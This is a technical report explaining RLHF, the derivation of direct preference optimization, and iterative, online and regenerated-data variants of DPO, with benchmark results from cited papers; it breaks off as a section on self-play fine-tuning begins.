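# Iterative DPO, self-play fine-tuning and self-rewarding models as low-cost substitutes for online RLHF

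## Preference training, DPO and the difference between offline and online data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It did much to turn text predictors into assistants, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Standard RLHF is *online*, meaning that throughout training the model writes new answers, a second model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes a lot of computing power and engineering. In May 2023 a group at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same goal through ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO is far simpler to run, but the model no longer writes new answers during training. From late 2023 researchers began to restore that step by running DPO in rounds, with fresh answers each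 time. Iterative DPO, self-play fine-tuning and self-rewarding models are all versions of this idea, and they differ mainly in who or what decides which answer is better.

### Imitation, then comparison

A freshly pretrained language model does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

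SFT is limited because its data doesn't show what a worse answer looks like. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So the next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt $x$, with one marked as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$.

To get from choices to something trainable, researchers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

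$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, 95%. This is a strong assumption (it rules out a population that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), but it is convenient. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, a property DPO depends on.

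### The standard pipeline

The widely copied RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang et al. (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked competing model responses to another 33,000. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because a model could score the responses. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

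The reward model, which supplies the scores, is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It trains on preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, so it learns to assign scores that make people's choices likely.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, should produce responses with high reward while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started from:

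$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

This is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own responses. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. This matters because the reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that moves too far can find gibberish that scores highly. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

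The first expectation is taken over $y \sim \pi$, meaning responses sampled from the policy itself, so in principle training requires new samples as the policy changes.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual algorithm for this. Because text comes in discrete tokens, one cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights. PPO instead samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected while lowering that of the rest. A clipping rule limits how far each batch can push the policy. To calculate the expected reward, PPO trains another network, the value network, which estimates the final reward from a partly written response. Subtracting that estimate makes the updates much less noisy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that PPO keeps four models in memory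 (policy, reference, reward and value) and generates text throughout training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a later variant, removes the value network by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing each response's score with the group's average.

### How DPO gets around the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the objective above has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy.

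Start by writing the KL term out and dividing through by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - r(x,y)/\beta\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and reweights every response by its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

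The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the bracket above becomes $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi^*(y|x) - \log Z(x)$. The average of the first part is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, and the second part does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

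Earlier work had already reached this point, and the formula was of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $h_\theta(y)$ for what is left of the reward, $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Ask that the policy make the recorded choices likely, and you have the DPO loss:

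$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $h_\theta$ in place of the score. This quantity is the implicit reward, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the implied chance of a person choosing the winner rises only from 50% to 53.5% with $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default. The loss therefore still has a gradient that raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. This gradient is weighted more heavily on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that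 without this weighting the model can degenerate.

### What this removed, and for whom

DPO needs no separate reward model, value network or text generation during training. It uses only two models, the policy being trained and a reference model. Lambert notes that one can compute the reference model's log-probabilities over the dataset in advance and store them instead of keeping the model loaded during training, which halves peak memory use. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

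DPO did well in its first tests, which used small models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The dialogue tests had no proper PPO comparison, since the only available PPO model did no better than its base model, so the results were never strong evidence that DPO beats well-run RL. According to Lambert, DPO comes out slightly behind in later controlled comparisons.

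Groups outside the big companies had good reason to accept DPO's slightly weaker results. Many had doubted that they needed RLHF at all, and Lambert attributes this doubt partly to preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which open projects could not afford. DPO does not itself make labels cheaper, but it works on any dataset of preference pairs, including public ones. In 2023, public datasets labelled by AI models appeared, and UltraFeedback was the first prominent example. A university group could now download the data and do preference training without reinforcement learning infrastructure. This approach took a few months to catch on. The first influential DPO models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, came out in late 2023, after their developers found that DPO needed a much lower learning rate than people had been using.

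### What it lost

The derivation of DPO starts from an average over the policy's own responses but ends with an average over a fixed dataset, so the loss can be computed even on text the policy would never produce. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that stays closer to the policy's own responses, sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model and then collecting preference labels. They also say that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, and most people did. When a different model wrote the responses, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred ones so that it resembles the source of the data.

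Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives A and B a probability of 40% each and C 20%. The dataset contains only comparisons of A with B, and A wins. One trained policy might end up at 80% A, 8% B and 12% C, and another at 10% A, 1% B and 89% C. Both make A ten times as likely as B, so their DPO loss is identical. If C is a terrible response, the second policy is far worse, but further training on the same dataset won't reveal the problem. Sampling a single response from the policy probably would. Real models have an astronomical number of possible responses that, like C, are missing from the dataset. Similar drift occurs in practice. Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fall, with the rejected response's falling faster, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses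 outside the dataset.

In theory, these differences should not matter. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, observe that the various methods all aim at the same optimal policy and would reach it given full coverage of the possible responses and infinite computation, neither of which is available in practice. They also point out that in ordinary online RLHF, no human looks at the new samples. A reward model scores them, and it learned from the same fixed comparisons that DPO uses. So if online training does better, the gain must come from something other than new human feedback.

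### One scale from offline to online

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat offline and online training as two ends of a spectrum in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which is more useful than treating them as two kinds of algorithm. In this setup, one copy of the model is trained and another generates the responses. The generating copy periodically receives the training copy's current weights. The synchronisation interval, $s$, is the number of training updates between those refreshes.

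| Regime | When the writer gets new weights | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never, once training has begun | infinite |
| Iterative | Once per round, typically after a full pass through the data | the length of a round |
| Semi-online | Every few updates | for example 5, 10 or 100 |
| Online | At every update | 1 |

The DPO loss has the same form at every setting of $s$ because it does not depend on where the responses came from. GRPO and PPO are much less flexible because their updates assume "on-policy" responses, meaning responses from the current policy or a slightly older copy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, a full pass through the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates, and training ran for 1,500 updates. Refreshing every 10 updates ($s = 10$) therefore means about 150 refreshes, while an iterative scheme with one refresh per pass would have fewer than 50.

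Offline data can still come from the model being trained. In these experiments, the offline run trains on responses that the starting model wrote, which is a milder condition than training on text from another source, and comparisons between papers often don't distinguish the two. The meaning of "online" also varies. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies iterative DPO and self-rewarding training as online methods, whereas this report places them between offline and online. Some companies have used "online" to mean collecting new human labels as the model improves. Ouyang and colleagues also mention this possibility, though most of their comparisons came from the SFT models. In this report, "online" requires new responses but not new human labels.

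### Three benchmarks and their judges

Most of the evidence on these methods consists of scores on three tests of open-ended chat. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 fixed instructions. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) filtered from 200,000 real user queries. MT-Bench, the oldest and smallest, scores answers to a short list of questions on a ten-point scale.

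In all three, the judge is a language model, usually some version of GPT-4. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. The worst known bias of these judges is towards long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be wordy instead of concise. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the score would have been if both answers were equally long, which narrows the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Where a paper reports only the raw win rate, some of the gain may come from longer answers.

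The benchmarks also differ in how finely they can measure. Li and colleagues calculated the share of pairs among 20 leading models that each benchmark could tell apart with statistical confidence. It was 87% for Arena-Hard (their own benchmark), 83% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and 23% for MT-Bench. A gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

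## Iterative DPO: sample, score, pair, train, repeat

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss but changes where the data comes from. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, an existing reward model scores them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt become a preference pair. Ordinary DPO on those pairs produces a new policy, which generates the responses for the next round. Because generation and training alternate, a group that can already run offline DPO only needs to add a way to generate text in bulk and a reward model, which it can often download.

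### One round in detail

Start with a policy $\pi_0$ (usually the SFT model), a reward model $r$, a number of responses per prompt $K$ and a number of rounds $T$. Then, for each round $t$ from 0 to $T-1$:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt $x$, sample $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the current policy $\pi_t$.
3. Compute the score $r(x, y_k)$ of every response.
4. Take the highest-scoring response as the winner $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as the loser $y_l$. Throw the others away.
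5. Train with the DPO loss on the new pairs, with or without the pairs from earlier rounds, to get $\pi_{t+1}$.
6. Copy $\pi_{t+1}$ into the generator and, in some versions, into the reference model as well.

Suppose $K = 4$ and the four responses to a prompt score 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.5. The pair consists of the responses that scored 2.1 and −1.5. DPO uses only their order, so the size of the gap plays no further part in training. (This wastes some information. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, use an AI judge's scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning instead, and report better results than with its pairwise choices.)

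As in any DPO run, the margin between the two implicit rewards starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. If training moves the winner's log-ratio to −2 and the loser's to −12, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, the margin is 1.0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$. The loss has more than halved, yet the winner is about seven times less likely than before training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, and the loser's log-ratio fell much further.

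The lost probability has gone to other responses, as it did to response C in the earlier example. The next round samples from the new policy, so if much of that probability went to a bad response, that response will probably appear among the samples, get a low score and become a loser.

Copying the new policy into the reference model resets both log-ratios to 0, so the loss on this pair returns to 0.693 although the policy hasn't changed. The weight on the pair's gradient rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and training pushes the two responses apart again as if for the first time. If the second round moves them by the same amounts as the first, their log-ratios against the original model end at −4 for the winner and −24 for the loser. Without the reset, the pair would start the second round with its margin of 1.0, and the push would be weaker.

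Over several rounds this changes what the method is aiming at. Recall that the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If every round reached its optimum and then reset the reference, the factors would multiply:

$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{T\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimal policy for a penalty of $\beta/T$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimal policy as a single round at $\beta = 0.033$, and the effective penalty approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If the reference is fixed instead, every round has the same optimal policy, and repetition only helps the model get closer to it. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

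### Where the method came from

The method emerged in the winter of 2023–24. Its name comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a Meta paper mainly about the pairwise cringe loss, a competitor to DPO. An earlier version of that loss had already been used to train models repeatedly on their own labelled outputs, and Xu and colleagues applied the same loop to DPO for comparison.

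The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. Round one was plain DPO on 10,000 pairs that people had labelled. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best and worst of each four to form a new pair. Round two trained the original fine-tuned model on the old and new pairs together. The models were tested on AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares their responses with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003. The second round raised DPO's win rate slightly, from 50.2% to 53.6%, without new human labels. A PPO model trained on the same human data scored 48.5%, and a model trained with the cringe loss scored 54.7% after two rounds.

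Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, reached the same procedure from theory. They treated RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action and gets feedback only on that action. They argue that standard offline methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if their data covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which is impractical for text. Collecting comparisons in batches as the policy improves removes this requirement, as long as the sampling includes exploration. In each pair, one response comes from the current best policy and the other from a nearby policy that differs from it where the data so far is least informative. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ features, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

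Their main experiment is an unusually clean comparison because it holds the number of labels constant. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, stood in for the human labeller, and the policy was a 3-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO received 77,000 labelled pairs at the start. The iterative version started with 25,000 and used the other 52,000 labels on responses collected during training. Its average reward, as scored by UltraRM, was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. When GPT-4 judged the two models on 100 prompts, it preferred the iterative one on 42 and the offline one on 13. The same number of labels therefore improved the model more when some of them were for its current responses. But most of the gain didn't require new UltraRM labels, since a variant that instead used a reward model fitted to the original pairs reached 2.59.

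At about the same time, the data company Snorkel AI released a model that showed the loop needs few resources. According to *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model answered each prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset several times, a 0.4-billion-parameter model called PairRM ranked the answers, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% for the starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to 26.4% for Snorkel's version. Snorkel reset the reference model to the previous round's policy, while Xiong and colleagues always kept the original one. Xiong and colleagues remark that Snorkel's choice resembles classic policy-gradient methods, which maximise the reward without a KL penalty, and this agrees with the formula above.

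### Online AI feedback

Google DeepMind's version generated new preference data for every update. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy, used a larger language model to choose the better one, took one DPO step and repeated the process. They queried the judge with the responses in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the response shown first. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the largest.

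Human raters compared online DPO with offline DPO, which had trained on existing human preferences. Online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8% on Reddit summaries, won 59% and lost 20% on a helpfulness test, and won 60% and lost 4% on a harmlessness test. When raters chose among four summaries, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, and those of two reinforcement-learning baselines 6% and 3%, with ties making up the rest. Offline DPO got sharply worse after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO kept improving. The online responses were longer, but raters still scored them higher at any given length.

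These are large differences, and fresh responses explain only part of them. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller judges and used Google's Gemini Pro to compare the results:

| Judge during training | Win rate against offline DPO | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% | 87% |

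When the judge was no bigger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, though human raters scored them almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Fresh responses with weak labels were therefore no better than old responses with human labels. Guo and colleagues also replaced the large judge with the reward model from one of their reinforcement-learning baselines and kept everything else online. That version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original. Both versions trained on fresh samples, so the difference must come from the labels.

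Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied pipelines that do SFT on one model's responses and then reinforcement learning on a stronger model's judgements. They attribute virtually all of the improvement from the second step to the judge being stronger than the SFT teacher. SFT on the stronger model's responses worked better. A small policy that improves under PaLM 2-L's judgements may likewise owe much of its gain to PaLM 2-L. But a weaker judge can still help. With PaLM 2-XS as the judge, the larger PaLM 2-S won 77% of helpfulness comparisons against its own SFT version and 59% against offline DPO. Guo and colleagues point out that choosing between two responses is easier than writing one.

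One practical advantage of a language model judge over a reward model is that changing the objective only takes a new prompt. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to prefer responses that were helpful and very short, average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Quality fell too, from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

The meaning of "iterative DPO" has since broadened. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, applies the term to methods where a stronger teacher helps produce each round's pairs. Self-play fine-tuning keeps the loop but uses human demonstrations as the preferred responses, and self-rewarding training has the policy judge its own responses.

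### RLHF Workflow, a complete open recipe

By early 2024 the loop was well known, but no open project had published everything needed to reproduce it at a competitive level. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) released the data, code and models for a full run. Its team, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, included some of the people who wrote the earlier theory paper.

RLHF Workflow starts from the base version of Llama 3 8B and does its own SFT on public instruction data, so that undisclosed training by Meta doesn't affect the result. Human labels were too expensive, so the paper trains a reward model on a large mixture of public preference datasets, including coding, mathematics and safety data. It also trains a pairwise model that reads two responses together and predicts the better one. The pairwise model is more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%) and about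 equal elsewhere. The paper still uses the ordinary reward model, because it needs only one pass per response, whereas comparing many responses in pairs takes much more computation, and because it gives a score from which a length penalty can be subtracted.

The run used 60,000 prompts from six public collections, split into three rounds of 20,000. The model generated half of the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes the output more varied). The paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another; at 16, each round requires generating and scoring 320,000 responses. Each prompt's best and worst responses formed a training pair, and prompts where the two were identical were discarded.

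In practice, this pairing replaces the theory's exploring policy, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Picking the best of $n$ samples shifts a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for $n = 8$. The best and worst of eight samples can therefore differ a good deal in quality while both remain the kind of text the model normally writes.

DPO training used $\beta = 0.1$ and made two passes over the pairs from all rounds so far. The reference model was always the SFT model, but each round started from the previous round's weights. Xiong and colleagues had restarted from the SFT model each time, and Dong and colleagues found that continuing instead halved the training time with no visible loss in performance.

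They also tried subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character in a response. In the earlier example, the response that scored 2.1 would lose first place to the one that scored 0.4 if it were more than 1,700 characters longer. The results were:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
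| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM as reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. It also beat Meta's chat version of the same 8B model, which scored 22.9% and 20.6% on those benchmarks, respectively. Knowledge and coding scores barely changed.

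Replacing the reward model with UltraRM lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points, leaving the model slightly below offline DPO on that test. UltraRM is worse than the original reward model at judging reasoning and has a stronger bias toward long responses. The length penalty cut average response length by about 40%, raised the length-controlled score and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long responses because it doesn't correct for length.

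They are also open about the limits of such scores. Their main iterative model scores slightly higher than an older GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 (31.3% to 30.2%) but well below it on Arena-Hard. With a different configuration of the AlpacaEval judge, the same model scores 37.2%. They could also raise the benchmark score to nearly 45%, but this caused a significant drop on academic tests, and they chose not to release that version as their main result.

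### Regenerating the data once

The variant that needs the least compute stops after one round. It keeps the prompts from a public preference dataset but replaces the responses, which came from a mixture of other models, with new ones from the model about to be trained. A reward model ranks the new responses, and DPO runs once on the result. Because the dataset is fixed before training starts, the training is effectively offline.

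Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made this a common setup, partly by accident. Their subject was a new loss. SimPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token and requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This needs no reference model, so the question of when to reset it doesn't arise. To test the loss on strong chat models, they needed preference data that suited those models. They took the UltraFeedback prompts, sampled five responses to each from the model itself at temperature 0.8, and kept the ones that PairRM ranked highest and lowest.

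Plain DPO on this regenerated data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and from 22.3% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard. SimPO reached 44.7% and 33.8%. A Gemma 2 9B model trained with SimPO and a stronger reward model went from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2. It also moved from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models.

Shen and colleagues used DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct to test how much of the benefit comes from the model's own responses. With UltraFeedback's original responses and GPT-4's labels, the model scored 20.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Relabelling the same responses with PairRM gave 20.8%, so the change of labeller made almost no difference. Replacing them with the model's own responses, still labelled by PairRM, raised the score by about three points to 23.7%, and raised Arena-Hard from 13.6% to 17.6%.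 The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose much more, from 16.4% to 25.2%, but responses also became about a third longer.

Further rounds did not obviously add much to the gain from one-time regeneration. Snorkel's iterated model and a single-pass DPO model from Meng and colleagues both start from Mistral-7B-Instruct and use the same prompt source and ranker. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, Snorkel's model scored 26.4% and the single-pass model 26.8%. Snorkel's model led on Arena-Hard, 20.7% to 16.3%, though its longer responses may have helped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Shen and colleagues' iterative method scored 46.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 33.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 44.7% and 33.8% for one pass of SimPO. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they cross papers and Meng and colleagues tuned their settings very carefully. Even so, they make it sensible to try one-time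 regeneration first.

This training can reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics, which chat benchmarks don't show. The DPO run that did so well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8%, though Mistral's barely changed. In *RLHF Workflow*, the same kind of training raised GSM8K accuracy, with a reward model whose training data included mathematics. Meng and colleagues list several possible causes of the drop, including the training data, the settings and the chat format used in testing. They also suggest that training may fail to make the winning responses more likely, as in the worked example.

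### Choices within the loop

Most published recipes settle their details by habit and convenience, and only some of these details have direct evidence behind them.

Guo and colleagues sample 2 responses per prompt, while others sample 4, 5, 8 or 16. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations for 2 responses, 2.1 for 4, 2.8 for 8 and 3.5 for 16. Each doubling requires twice as much generation and widens the gap by less. A wider gap should make the label more reliable, which matters because a model's own responses resemble each other, and a reward model can easily misorder two near-copies. On a scale where identical texts score 1, Shen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.86 between winner and loser in self-generated pairs, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback. But sampling more responses also makes it more likely that one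 scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

The same argument supports pairing the best response with the worst. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap of 3.6 in the example corresponds to a 97% chance that a person would agree with the label, compared with 67% for the two middle responses, whose gap is 0.7. But the case for this pairing rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Xu and colleagues say they did not explore other pairings, and Dong and colleagues argue for theirs without testing an alternative. Xiong and colleagues got their gains by instead pairing a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The best and worst responses also may not make the most useful pair. If the worst of sixteen responses is obviously broken, the pair teaches the model to avoid something it rarely does.

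The evidence on prompts is indirect. Dong and colleagues used new prompts in every round, and Xu and colleagues used new ones in their second. This spreads the training over more topics and makes it harder for the policy to memorise particular answers. If prompts run out, the model can write more. Shen and colleagues had their model write instructions in the style of UltraFeedback's, and DPO on these did slightly better than DPO on the originals (26.0% against 23.7% on AlpacaEval 2). They also varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher peak performance and steadier training. Once rounds were small, shrinking them further helped little, and they settled on 20,000 pairs per round. Responses also got longer as iteration continued.

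Whether to keep old pairs depends partly on how one views DPO. If it is estimating a reward function, as in Xiong and colleagues' theory, every comparison is evidence about the same function, and discarding any loses information. If it is correcting the current policy's mistakes, pairs from three rounds ago are mostly about mistakes the policy no longer makes. Both approaches work. Xu and colleagues kept the original human pairs, which also guards against relying entirely on the reward model, while Shen and colleagues trained each round only on new pairs.

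Researchers also disagree about whether to reset the reference model. Shen and colleagues reset it every round and think this partly explains why iteration helps, but they refreshed the generator at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The formula given earlier suggests that a reset lets the policy move further for the same $\beta$, which is useful when the starting model is weak and the reward model is good, but dangerous when the reward model has faults to exploit. SimPO drops the reference altogether. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this avoids an outdated reference but leaves the model freer to drift or collapse.

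The last choice, an added likelihood term, has the best evidence, at least for reasoning. It deals directly with winners that become less likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The extra term is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner, averaged over its $|y_w|$ tokens and weighted by $\lambda$. In the worked example, the DPO loss alone is low even with the winner at −2, because the loser is at −12, whereas the added term still pushes the winner back up. This matters more for mathematics than for chat, because two solutions may be the same except for one wrong digit, and lowering the probability of the wrong one also lowers that of all the correct steps they share.

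*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) bases its method on this. In each round, the model writes several worked solutions to every problem. Solutions with the right final answer become winners, and those with a wrong answer become losers. Training then uses DPO plus the likelihood term, which the paper calls crucial for performance. The method outperforms both SFT and standard DPO.

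Meng and colleagues' results also support this, although they did not set out to test it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine different losses on the same regenerated data. Four of the losses include a likelihood term for the winner, and the models trained with them scored 64.6% to 67.4% on GSM8K, close to the original 68.7%. The other five, including DPO and SimPO, ended between 43.9% and 58.2%. However, the four models trained with the term scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 27% to 31%, compared with 33% to 45% for the others. The term also did not always preserve GSM8K performance. On a weaker Mistral model, one of the losses that include it lowered the score from 28% to 5%.

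The likelihood term matters less for open-ended chat. Shen and colleagues found that adding it to iterative DPO had only a marginal effect. It clearly helped when they combined it with a modified DPO loss, which requires a larger margin on pairs where the reference model already gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. On its own, the modified loss lowered the probabilities of both responses. Adding the likelihood term largely stopped this drop and gave better results at the same response length. Their full method, AIPO, combines the modified loss with the likelihood term.

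## Self-play fine-tuning: the model's own answers as the losing side

Iterative DPO needs something to rank the new responses. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels or reward model because it reuses the SFT dataset, which already contains a good response to every prompt. It assumes that this response is better than whatever the model writes, so the dataset's response is always the winner and the model's own the loser. Chen, Deng and colleagues at UCLA introduced the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024).

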